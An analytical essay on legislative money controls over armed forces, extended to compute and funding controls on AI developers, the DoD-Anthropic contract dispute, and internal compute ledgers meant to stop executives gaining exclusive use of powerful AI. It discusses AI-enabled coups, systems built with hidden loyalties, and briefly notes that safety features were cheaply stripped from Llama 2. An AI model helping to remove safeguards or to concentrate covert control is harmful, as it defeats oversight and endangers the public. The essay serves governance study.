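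*Pentagon accepts $130 million donation to help pay the military* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) reports that the administration said it had used $6.5 billion to meet one payroll. The $130 million gift equaled 2 percent of that, or roughly $100 for each active-duty service member. It could not have kept the armed forces running through a shutdown, but it would have funded the contras several times over. Private gifts threaten legislative control mainly when the activity they fund is small and the donor cares about it.

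Congress has handled much larger gifts without losing control. Allies pledged about $54 billion toward the American costs of the 1991 Gulf War, most of it in cash. Congress had the cash paid into a special account, and DoD could not spend it without an appropriation.

### Does independent income keep soldiers out of politics?

Some people argue that the military's independent income is worth tolerating to preserve civilian rule. Officers who can count on new equipment and comfortable pensions have less reason to overthrow a government. A new democracy may also be too weak to take their money away, and trying could provoke a coup.

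Chile and Indonesia give this argument some support. Chile's elected governments left the copper law in place for almost three decades after the dictatorship, and the army did not seize power again. Indonesia's military gave up its reserved seats in parliament in 2004 while it still had most of its businesses. In both countries, though, officers had other reasons to withdraw, including public hostility to military rule, so it is hard to know how much the money mattered.

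Control over their own money has not always kept armed forces from overthrowing governments. Chile's copper law was already 15 years old when the army overthrew President Salvador Allende in 1973. Egypt's 2012 constitution left the military budget to a council in which officers had great influence, but the army removed the elected president the next year. Pakistan's armed forces had business interests from the 1950s and still took power in 1977 and 1999. Ayesha Siddiqa valued these interests at about $20 billion in *Military Inc.* (2007), but the estimate is rough because it includes land and other assets without public accounts.

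Independent income also gives officers something to protect from civilians. In 2012 an Egyptian general said publicly that the armed forces would fight to keep their projects. A new government may still be wise to let the military keep such income for a few years, but it should set an end date and require published accounts from the start. Indonesia's civilian leaders set a date without knowing what the military owned.

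## What makes a money control work

Indonesia's civilian leaders faced a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more about the work and may have different goals. A legislature that funds an army depends on officials and officers in the same way, and it can use money to monitor and punish them.

### Feaver's account of obedience

The political scientist Peter Feaver applied this idea to civilian control of the military in *Armed servants* (2003). In his account, officers "work" when they do what civilians want and "shirk" when they do something else, even if they put effort into it. Their choice depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish them for shirking. Civilians decide how closely to watch. They usually watch less closely when watching takes more resources, according to *Civilian Rumsfeld*, the Ashbrook Center's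 review of the theory.

Samuel Huntington held that professional officers obey civilians who leave military matters to them. Feaver replied that, by many of Huntington's own measures, American civilians had not left officers alone during the Cold War, and the United States prevailed anyway. The review essay *Agency Theory* describes a different explanation from Michael Desch, that civilian control is weakest when a country faces little outside threat. If he is right, a legislature may get more obedience in dangerous times regardless of its budget rules.

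The principal in Feaver's theory is the civilian executive, so the theory has to be extended by another level to cover legislatures. Congress pays for an armed force that the president commands. An officer therefore answers to two principals, and the president can promote officers for conduct that Congress wants to punish. In the border barrier transfers and the Iran-Contra affair, the president or his staff defied Congress, not generals acting on their own.

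Control over money serves as monitoring when officials have to disclose something to get funds or move them. Justification books, apportionments and reprogramming requests work this way. It serves as punishment when the legislature responds to a breach by cutting a later budget or tightening transfer rules. A refusal can also leave an agent unable to pay for an activity, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

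### When shirking pays

Suppose an Air Force office wants a radar that Congress has refused to fund. Hiding the work in a broad operating account would be worth $10 million to the office. It estimates a 20 percent chance that the committees will notice and, if they do, a 50 percent chance that they will cut $60 million from programs it values. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × $60 million, or $6 million, so the office expects to gain by hiding the work.

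| Situation | Chance of discovery | Chance of punishment if discovered | Loss, $ million | Expected penalty, $ million | Does shirking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad account | 20% | 50% | 60 | 6 | Yes |
| Detailed budget lines | 50% | 50% | 60 | 15 | No |
| Detailed lines, but a donor replaces $40 million | 50% | 50% | 20 | 5 | Yes |
| Detailed lines, but the committees rarely punish | 50% | 10% | 60 | 3 | Yes |

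The example leaves out officials' sense of duty, which probably helps explain why most of them comply with the Antideficiency Act even though its criminal penalties go unused. The calculation also treats the office as a single person. A budget cut hurts everyone in the organization, including people who opposed the breach, while the official who ordered the breach may have retired.

### Six conditions

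To deter shirking, the legislature needs to notice a breach, impose a loss that the agent cannot make up elsewhere, and be willing to impose it. If it wants to stop an activity and not just make it expensive, it also has to act in time. These requirements give six conditions for an effective money control:

1. **The principal can see the spending.** The National Reconnaissance Office built up a reserve of nearly $4 billion in secret accounts that outsiders could not examine.
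2. **The grant is specific enough for a breach to be recognized.** The 1973 ban on American combat in Indochina named the countries and the date, so nobody could have mistaken a later bombing raid for a permitted one.
3. **The agent has no substitute source.** Saudi gifts kept the contras supplied after Congress had cut their American funding to zero.
4. **The refusal takes effect before the act is complete.** Prussia's lower house struck out the money for new regiments in 1862, after the king had already created them.
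5. **A breach is punished.** GAO found that DoD had broken the law in the Bergdahl exchange, but nobody suffered a penalty for it.
6. **The principal can bear the cost of refusing.** Congress gave President Bush his Iraq war money in 2007 partly because members feared that voters would accuse them of abandoning the troops.

The six conditions come from the same cases that illustrate them, so those cases cannot test them. A control can also be useful without meeting all six. A legislature that can see the spending but is unwilling to punish anyone may still embarrass a ministry into changing its plans, as British auditors sometimes do.

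The conditions also affect one another. A specific refusal usually harms the principal less than a general one. Withholding a defense secretary's travel money inconveniences one official, while refusing a whole defense bill affects more than a million people who have done nothing wrong.

Even a clear breach may go unpunished. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares two American generals who clearly resisted presidential policy. Douglas MacArthur defied President Truman during the Korean War, and Colin Powell obstructed President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Truman dismissed MacArthur, but Clinton kept Powell. A president who wants to punish a popular general has to consider the political damage to himself, much as Congress does when it considers cutting off funds for a war.

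### Congress and the decision to fight

Research suggests that Congress has more influence over war than its record of enacted funding cutoffs implies. In *While Dangers Gather*, Howell and Pevehouse (2007) found that the party balance in Congress affected presidents' decisions about using American force after the Second World War, especially for larger deployments to less strategically important places. Members often exerted this influence by speaking to the media and raising public doubts instead of passing laws. Brulé called the evidence convincing in a scholarly review of the book.

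Congress can also affect a war that has already begun. Kriner's *After the Rubicon* disputes the view that Congress becomes irrelevant once troops are abroad, and describes several ways legislators influence how presidents conduct a war. One likely reason is that presidents expect to be blamed for failure, though they can share the blame if they went to Congress first. *Defeat is an orphan* models the political damage to a leader when a war ends badly, and presents evidence that the lack of formal approval from Congress substantially constrains presidents.

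In *War Powers Reform*, the legal scholar Matthew Waxman draws on this research to argue that stricter legal rules on starting wars would change less than reformers expect, because political checks are already strong. He would put more effort into oversight before and during wars, including better hearings.

These findings are weaker evidence for the power of the purse than they may seem, because they concern party balance and public criticism rather than appropriations. A president may hesitate because he fears losing an election rather than funding. Researchers also have to infer how many wars presidents avoided, since a war that never started leaves few records.

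The Iran campaign fits the pattern that Howell and Pevehouse found, but it also shows how little restraint that pattern implies when the president's party controls Congress. After American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the Senate voted 53 to 47, nearly along party lines, against requiring approval for further action (Ruhl 2026, *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*). President Trump began a much longer campaign about eight months later. Iran was also a strategically important target, and the research suggests that Congress has less influence in such cases.

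In *National Security Law and the Power of the Purse* (1994), William Banks and Peter Raven-Hansen treat appropriations as a central means for Congress to take part in national security decisions, and defend its right to attach restrictions to them within constitutional limits. The book is mainly law and history, so it is better evidence of what Congress may do than of how often a restriction changes a president's mind.

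### How military budgets affect coups

An American general who loses funding may complain to Congress, but officers in some countries may attempt a coup. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) model this choice in *When to Expect a Coup D’État?*. The expected value of a coup is *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the chance that it succeeds, *B* is the plotters' gain from success and *C* is their payoff from failure, which is normally negative. Officers have reason to attempt a coup if this value exceeds that of their present position.

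A budget cut worsens the army's present position and can increase *B*, because the plotters could restore the money once in power. But a poorer army may be less able to seize the capital, which lowers *p*. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which is that a stronger military is more satisfied with things as they are but also more capable of taking over.

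Collier and Hoeffler (2006), in *Grand Extortion*, model the military as a possible protection racket. Let *M* be the military spending a government would choose if nobody threatened it, and *r* the coup risk per unit of spending, so the total risk is about *rM*. If officers make no threats, a government facing a higher *r* will choose a smaller army.

Suppose the officers demand that spending rise by a fraction *t*, and threaten to increase the coup risk by a larger fraction *z* if the government refuses. Refusing adds (*z* − *t*)*rM* to the risk compared with giving in. Giving in means paying for more defense than the country needs, a loss of *cM*²*t*²/2, where *c* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. The government gives in if this loss is smaller than the added risk. Officers risk a purge for making the threat, so they make it only when *r* is high enough to get them an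 increase worth that risk.

To test this, Collier and Hoeffler had to separate the effect of budgets on coups from the effect of coups on budgets. They used factors such as neighboring countries' military spending, which should affect a government's defense budget but not directly affect its risk of a coup. In their worldwide data on successful coups, governments responded to rising coup risk by spending less on the military when the risk was up to about 9 percent a year. Above that level, they responded to rising risk by spending more, as the extortion theory predicts.

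The extra spending did not significantly reduce coup risk in the worldwide data, but it did in Africa. For Africa, the researchers also had records of 145 plots that went no further, 109 failed attempts and 82 successful coups. The effect was weaker for plots and attempts than for successful coups. Collier and Hoeffler acknowledge that African budgets may instead have been higher because governments were paying for rival forces to keep the army in check, though they think this explanation fits the worldwide results poorly.

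In a study of 153 countries from 1963 to 1999, Gabriel Leon found that coups were more likely when military spending was low relative to a country's own average, according to a summary by Econlib (2016). A one-standard-deviation increase in spending lowered the chance of a coup in an average five-year period from 18 to 8 percent.

Jonathan Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, reached a similar figure using annual data on 151 states from 1962 to 2008, but measured spending per soldier instead of the military's share of the economy. Moving from a low-spending state (the 20th percentile) to a high-spending one (the 80th) reduced the chance of a coup attempt from 3.3 to 1.9 percent a year. Better-funded armies that attempted a coup were also less likely to succeed, which is evidence against the fear that money mainly makes soldiers more dangerous.

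### Whether cutting the budget provokes a coup

These results suggest that a legislature that cuts an army's budget to keep it under control may give the army a reason to seize power. The evidence supports this in countries where coups are already fairly likely, but only indirectly, because the main studies compare levels of spending, not cuts. Powell wanted to study grievances such as pay cuts but found no reliable data on cuts that soldiers accepted quietly. Leon's measure comes closer, but military spending can fall as a share of the economy when the economy grows, even if no soldier loses pay.

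It is hard to identify the cause of a single coup attempt. Any of three explanations could account for the one that failed in Turkey in July 2016. Leon pointed out afterward that military spending had dropped sharply as a share of the economy in the preceding years, and that President Erdoğan had been appointing officers for loyalty instead of merit. One reader of the Econlib article objected that the plotters were a small faction with other motives, not the military's leadership.

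Losing political power may provoke officers as much as losing money. *Getting a Seat at the Table* examined military officers' seats in national cabinets and state councils from 1969 to 2008, and found strong evidence that large cuts in those seats led to coup attempts. A government that cuts the military budget may well be removing officers from office at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which loss led to a coup attempt.

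Other research suggests the opposite. Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization* compared 80 transitions to democracy between 1950 and 2010. New democracies had a 40 percent chance of falling to a coup within ten years if the former dictator had spent more than 30 percent of the budget on the military, compared with less than 10 percent where the military had been weakest.

The two sets of findings may be compatible. A dictator who fears his army may pay it generously, leaving his successors with a powerful force that expects the payments to continue. Brookings argues that new democracies often misjudge how far they can push such a military. On this reading, a small military budget is safer in the long run, but cutting a large one is dangerous.

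It is also unclear how reliable any single estimate is. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 proposed causes of coups in data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They ran more than three million statistical models to see which results held when the other factors in the model changed. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence were particularly robust causes. The researchers describe the evidence on governments' efforts to prevent coups as mixed, including the evidence on the danger of sudden budget cuts.

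*Military spending as a coup-proofing strategy* (Sabaté Domingo, Espuelas and Herranz-Loncán, 2017), a study of Spain from 1850 to 1915, argues that total spending may be the wrong thing to measure, because a steady total can hide changes in what the army buys. Officers might tolerate losing a new ship more readily than a pay cut. A cautious legislature would therefore refuse particular weapons or operations first and leave ordinary wages alone.

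Governments can also make coups harder to carry out by dividing the armed forces among rival organizations. Powell found that this did not reduce the number of attempts, but that, by one measure, moving from a low to a high degree of division cut their success rate from 69 to 36 percent. Such divisions can ruin an army, though. President Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire deterred coups for decades with competing guard and paramilitary units, but this left him with a force that could barely fight.

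The risk of a coup also varies widely between countries. In Collier and Hoeffler's worldwide model, a country with average characteristics had a coup risk of 1.57 percent a year, while one with the best value on every factor had a risk of 0.001 percent. Even if a budget cut doubled the lower figure, it would remain negligible. The leaders of a new democracy may have to consider the risk of a coup when they refuse military funding, while members of Congress who refuse money for a war have to worry about voters.

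## Compute and funding as outside controls on AI developers

An AI developer gets its money from sales, investors and loans rather than from a legislature, so an outsider who wants to restrain it must control something else that it needs and cannot easily replace. A government can restrict access to computing hardware, and a cloud or chip company can refuse to supply the developer. An investor can withhold new capital, and a large customer can stop buying.

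### Why compute is easier to control than code

Most proposals concern compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the idea its fullest early statement, although others had written about it before. Several of the group worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They compare compute with a developer's other needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, and argue that it is easier to govern for four reasons:

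1. Outsiders can detect it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, in data centers that need a great deal of power and cooling.
2. Its holder can exclude others. Whoever has a chip can cut off other users, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. Anyone can copy an algorithm after its publication.
3. Regulators can quantify it, because chips have known speeds and people can count them.
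4. Few firms make it. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-center AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced.

These claims are largely right about hardware, but a regulator needs the owner's records to learn what a data center's chips are computing, because a satellite photograph does not show that.

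A regulator can also convert a limit on computing operations into chip-hours and dollars. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 94 million chip-hours on chips that can perform 990 trillion operations a second but average 30 percent of that speed. At $5.60 per chip-hour, the price that Sastry and colleagues assumed, the training costs roughly $520 million.

Control of compute has three proposed uses. Visibility means learning who is building what, for example by requiring reports of large training runs. Allocation means steering compute toward particular projects or countries. Enforcement means using compute to make developers obey rules. For example, a cloud company could withhold capacity until a developer submits a safety audit, or several parties could have to approve a large training run, much as more than one person must authorize unlocking an American nuclear weapon.

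Outsiders also have less control over a developer that owns its chips than over one that rents them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a government cannot take back a chip after export, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. A developer that rents its chips is somewhat like an army that depends on annual appropriations, while one that owns them is closer to James II, to whom Parliament granted revenues for life.

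### Rules that governments have adopted

Governments have done more to gain visibility than to limit what their own developers can do.

| Measure | What it covers | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Risk assessments, incident reports, notice to the European Commission | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's frontier AI law | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Incident reports, and safety plans from the largest developers | In force since January 2026 |
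| New York's RAISE Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US chip export rules | Advanced AI chips bound for China and some other countries | A license | In force since October 2022, with many changes |
| US customer checks by cloud companies | Foreign customers who rent enough compute for a very large training run | Identity checks and reports | Proposed in January 2024 |

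None of the three threshold laws limits how much compute a developer may use. A company that crosses a threshold must give the authorities information, but it can keep training. The thresholds are therefore more like the reports DoD sends Congress on its budget lines than a refusal of funds.

The export rules do block some chip sales, but they target foreign developers and are negotiable. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved buyers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. That revenue would give the government less reason to block further sales.

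Egan and Heim proposed the customer checks because the export rules let Chinese organizations rent through the cloud the same chips they could not buy. They opposed a complete ban on these rentals, partly because it would push customers toward non-American suppliers. President Biden ordered checks on foreign customers in 2023, but the Commerce Department had not finished its rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation also ended a federal requirement to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

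### How thresholds go out of date

Developers keep getting the same performance from less compute, but estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition had halved about every 16 months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

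The difference matters for a fixed legal threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. If the requirement halves every 16 months, it will be 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations in four years, still above the European threshold. If it halves every eight months, it will be 1.6 × 10²⁴, and a developer could reach the capability without triggering any of the three laws.

Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will keep needing more compute, so a threshold can still identify the few leading companies. This is a good defense if the main worry is what those companies will do next, but a poor one if it is a particular capability, such as designing a pathogen, that remains dangerous when weaker developers acquire it. Sastry and colleagues accept that other rules must cover specialized models that need little compute, and they recommend reviewing thresholds at least once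 a year.

Controls on training can also come too late. A thief can copy a finished model, and running it takes far less compute than training it. Researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety features from a version of Llama 2, which Meta had released publicly.

### Suppliers who need their customers

Anthropic's finances show how much a supplier could lose by refusing to serve a large AI developer. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in its November 10 filing for a public share offering. Nearly all of this is for compute and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the year to September 2027.

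Some of these suppliers also planned to invest more in Anthropic. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*, Anthropic arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately to a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC. A chip company that refused to supply Anthropic would lose sales and reduce the value of its Anthropic shares, while its competitors could take some of the orders.

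TSMC would be much harder to replace, because competing chip designers depend on its factories. But it has no obvious reason to police the companies that buy chips from its customers. Sastry and colleagues saw little sign that compute companies were using their position for political ends, and they warned that the profit motive encourages cloud companies to grant too much access. They would have regulators decide who gets compute and cloud companies carry out those decisions.

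### How independent Anthropic's revenue makes it

Anthropic took in $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and about $11.6 billion in the second, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). It took in nearly $17 billion in the third. These figures are fairly reliable because they come from a securities filing, and companies risk legal penalties for misstatements in such filings. OpenAI had not gone public by then, so outsiders had to rely on company statements and press reports for its revenue figures.

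The more widely quoted "run rate" of $81 billion at the end of October is less informative. Anthropic calculates it by scaling up 28 days of usage fees and one month of subscriptions to a full year, so it measures how fast money was coming in rather than how much the company had received.

The filing's nine-month net loss of $104 billion, by contrast, makes Anthropic's finances look worse than they were. About $94.3 billion of it was a non-cash charge, recorded because Anthropic's rising value made its convertible notes and similar instruments worth more. The operating loss was $693 million in the first half of the year and about 3 percent of revenue in the third quarter. Customers were therefore paying for nearly all of Anthropic's current operations, and it needed investors mainly to expand.

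Investors had been willing to provide that money. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* cites reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. Anthropic expected the November offering and private sale to bring in another $84.6 billion after fees, more than all its compute commitments due in the following year. If both succeeded on those terms, no single investor could stop the company that year by withholding money.

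Investors would also have little power over money they had already paid in. A share purchase is like an appropriation with no expiry date. Under the proposed structure, investors could sell their shares but could not remove the management, because Anthropic's seven founders would together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would elect most of the board.

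This independence could make Anthropic either safer or more dangerous. In September 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei called for AI models to be improved more slowly, and founders with a majority can slow down even if shareholders want faster growth. They can also speed up when shareholders are worried. But investors would not necessarily press for caution. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that the filing listed the company's conflict with the Trump administration as a risk, which gives shareholders a reason to want a settlement.

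### DoD's attempt to remove Anthropic's restrictions

In that conflict, a government used its position as a customer to try to change a developer's conduct. In July 2025 DoD gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how DoD used Claude and could not alter or shut down a model that DoD had installed.

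That autumn DoD demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in the second. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, DoD would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Hegseth said DoD might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

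Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

The agreement itself gave DoD little leverage because it was worth at most $100 million a year, about half of 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized first-quarter revenue. The contractor ban was a much larger threat. Anthropic told a court that it could cost the company hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its revenue still more than doubled in the next quarter, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

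DoD also found it hard to do without Claude. It gave itself six months to phase the model out, and on March 4 an under secretary told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April, news outlets were reporting that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

Two courts have reached different results under separate laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, although DoD remained free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. The majority held that the designation depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The dissenting judge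 said the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The appeals ruling lets DoD keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it.

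DoD's pressure thus removed most of Anthropic's restrictions, but not the two Anthropic cared about most. Government contracts may not make AI developers more careful, since in this case DoD was trying to remove limits the developer had adopted for safety. DoD has a reasonable argument that a private company should not decide how an elected government uses its armed forces. That argument supports buying from someone else, but it does not justify forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work.

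Congress could settle the underlying question with a spending prohibition, such as one barring DoD from using funds for AI surveillance of Americans without a warrant. That would bind DoD whichever company supplied the software. Congress had a much smaller role in this dispute. The law required Hegseth to notify several committees of the designation by letter, but he did not explain in his letters which milder measures DoD had considered.

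### Who meets the six conditions

The conditions for an effective money control apply to AI developers too, with compute, capital or sales taking the place of an appropriation.

| Condition | Government, through compute rules | Cloud or chip supplier | Investor | Large customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the activity | Large training runs, if companies report them | Amount of compute, but often not its purpose | Company accounts | Mostly its own use |
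| Can recognize a breach | Yes for a number of operations, less so for danger | If the contract sets clear terms | Rarely | If the contract sets clear terms |
| Company lacks a substitute | Mostly, for advanced chips | Only for a few suppliers | No, while others want to invest | No, if it has many customers |
| Can act in time | If it knows before training starts | Yes, for rented compute | Only before paying | Often only after release |
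| Will punish a breach | Depends on who governs | Unlikely | May sell shares | May cancel |
| Can bear the cost of refusing | Less easily if it fears foreign rivals | Loses sales | Loses some of its investment | Loses a useful product |

The main weakness of private holders of these controls is that a developer can replace them. Anthropic said that more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had each brought in at least $100,000 over a year, so most of them could individually leave without seriously harming it. A company's own staff may be harder to replace. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a DoD contract, after employees protested. A government that controls advanced chips is in the strongest position if it cooperates with the other countries in the supply chain.

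### The danger of a single controller

If compute works as a control because developers need it, whoever controls it gains great power over them. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that officials could use that power to suppress dissent or entrench themselves, and that companies could try to use it against competitors. Requiring several parties to approve a training run would prevent one person from acting alone, but would also let each party block useful research.

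"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" proposes five safeguards for controls on computing. The controls should exclude small-scale and non-AI computing, protect private information, and apply only to harms so severe that penalties afterwards would come too late. Governments should review the controls often, and the law should limit officials' powers and provide for court review, internal inspectors and public reports. Narrow rules are feasible because data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips produced in 2022.

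The Anthropic dispute makes the objection more serious. If the administration had been able to cut off a developer's compute in February 2026, it could have used that power to punish the same criticism. Court review helped Anthropic, but the first final ruling came six months after the ban, and a developer without compute might not survive that long.

A safer law would let officials cut off compute only when a developer broke a published rule that applied to all developers. In an emergency they could act immediately, but the order would lapse after perhaps 30 days unless a court confirmed it. Officials would then have to justify continuing the cutoff, instead of the company having to survive without compute until it won its case.

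## Compute budgets inside an AI company

An outsider who controls an AI developer's chips can limit how much computing the whole company does, but executives decide which teams get the chips and how they use them. Executives divide the total much as DoD divides a lump sum from Congress, except that no committee expects a table showing how they divided it. A regulator who knows only the total cannot tell whether 2,000 chips are being used to serve customers or to run a private project for the chief executive.

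### How a few executives could gain exclusive use

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes three ways AI could help a very small group seize a country. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. They could build systems with hidden loyalties. Or a few people could have exclusive use of systems far better than anyone else's. The argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy, which Forethought considered well beyond the systems of April 2025.

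Compute matters most for exclusive use, which could come about in four steps:

1. Companies keep their most dangerous systems from the public and from most of their own employees.
2. Chief executives exempt themselves, for example by claiming that unrestricted access makes them more productive.
3. AI systems take over AI research, so fewer employees need the best models and fewer people know what those models can do.
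4. Senior people use their influence over compute allocation to direct more of it to their own projects.

The argument depends most on the third step. While AI research still needs many people with access to the best models, any of them can object or tell a journalist. If AI systems replace those people, the company loses this unplanned check. Forethought illustrates the danger with hypothetical scenarios, since no executive has yet had such systems. The scenarios make the danger plausible but give little idea of how likely it is.

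### Safeguards proposed in 2025

Forethought wants companies to log and review how their staff use AI, to divide development among separate teams, and to build security that holds against even the most senior executives. Companies would tell trusted outsiders who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute. The outsiders would include auditors and legislators from all major parties, and the public would get a redacted version. Projects that need a lot of compute could require approval from more people. No team or small group of executives should have much more compute for AI research than anyone else.

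*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) focuses on internal deployment, which means making an AI system available only inside the company that built it. It proposes an internal team to test each system and enforce limits on its use, and an independent board to decide whether the company may use it. The board would also write a policy naming who may use the system and for what. Staff with the fullest access might need security clearances, and no employee should be able to do a large, unmonitored fine-tuning run (further training of a finished model). The company would keep records for auditors, who could include resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants.

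The two proposals differ on how much to make public. Forethought would ideally publish everything that does not help attackers or reveal trade secrets, while Stix and colleagues would give the public only an outline, partly to avoid speeding up a race between developers. For compute, a company could largely address both concerns by publishing totals for broad purposes and showing individual projects to cleared reviewers, much as the US government does with intelligence spending.

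An executive who wants exclusive access may also be able to abolish the safeguards. Stix and colleagues warn that an outside board's strength depends on how much authority it has and how well it is protected from being disbanded or overruled. Forethought replies that executives need other parties' consent to remove some safeguards, such as contract terms with a government. It also expects that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. This is a reasonable argument for modest safeguards, but such safeguards offer little protection against someone who has already decided to seize power.

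### A compute ledger

The military controls suggest a stricter arrangement, in which a ledger sets in advance how a company's chips may be used. Nobody appears to have proposed the full arrangement. The fixed grants, the consent threshold and the penalty for executives are new and modeled on the military rules, while the other parts adapt proposals from 2025.

| Part of the ledger | Military model | Nearest existing proposal |
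|---|---|---|
| Grants of chip-hours by purpose, amount and period | Appropriation | Forethought: disclose who uses how much compute, and for what |
| Outside consent for large moves between purposes | Prior approval | Forethought: more approvals for compute-heavy projects |
| Independent comptroller | GAO | Stix and colleagues: audit records, perhaps resident inspectors |
| Cleared reviewers for secret projects | Committee access to special access programs | Both: share sensitive information with selected insiders and officials |
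| Penalty for using chips without a grant | Antideficiency Act | Stix and colleagues: automatic lockouts, which stop a use but do not punish anyone |

A grant might give the safety team 40 million chip-hours for the first quarter of 2027. Executives could shift small amounts to other uses freely, but they would need consent from reviewers who do not work for them to shift more. The comptroller would compare the grants with the cluster's records of which jobs ran. At least two cleared reviewers would see the real purpose and size of any secret project, so executives could not use a code name to hide it from everyone outside their circle.

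The penalty is the hardest part to design. The comptroller could withdraw chips from an unauthorized project at once, but the company's board would have to discipline the executive behind it, who may have chosen the board's members. A legal duty to report violations to a regulator would help, as long as the comptroller's job did not depend on the executives.

Reviewers would also slow down research and learn trade secrets. Congressional committees have taken months to answer DoD's requests, a delay no AI company would accept. A deadline of a few days for each answer would limit the delay, and most experiments would fall below the review threshold.

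### Working out the threshold

Suppose a company has a cluster of 200,000 chips, and an executive reserves 1 percent of it, or 2,000 chips, for a private project. Each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is roughly 40 percent of the top speed of the chip in the earlier cost example. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the project gets

2,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 31.5 million ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

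GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to outside estimates. One percent of the cluster could therefore support a training run of that size every year. Better algorithms would probably make the new model considerably more capable than GPT-4, though well behind the company's best models. The run would also stay below the 10²⁶ operations at which the California and New York laws apply.

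| Share of the cluster | Chips | Time to reach 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 1 year |
| 10% | 20,000 | About 5 weeks |
| 100% | 200,000 | Under 4 days |

Each of these runs takes about 17.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $98 million at the earlier price of $5.60 per chip-hour. The ledger should therefore limit total chip-hours over a year, not the share of the cluster in use on a given day. A percentage limit would also loosen as the company grew, since the same 2,000 chips would be 0.2 percent of a million-chip fleet.

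A threshold of 1 million chip-hours a year for each project would be less than 0.06 percent of the cluster's annual total. A project could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations within that limit, roughly 6 percent of the GPT-4-sized run. A project as large as that run, using 2,000 chips continuously, would need consent within its first month, so reviewers would know about it long before the model was finished.

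### Why metering catches training better than misuse

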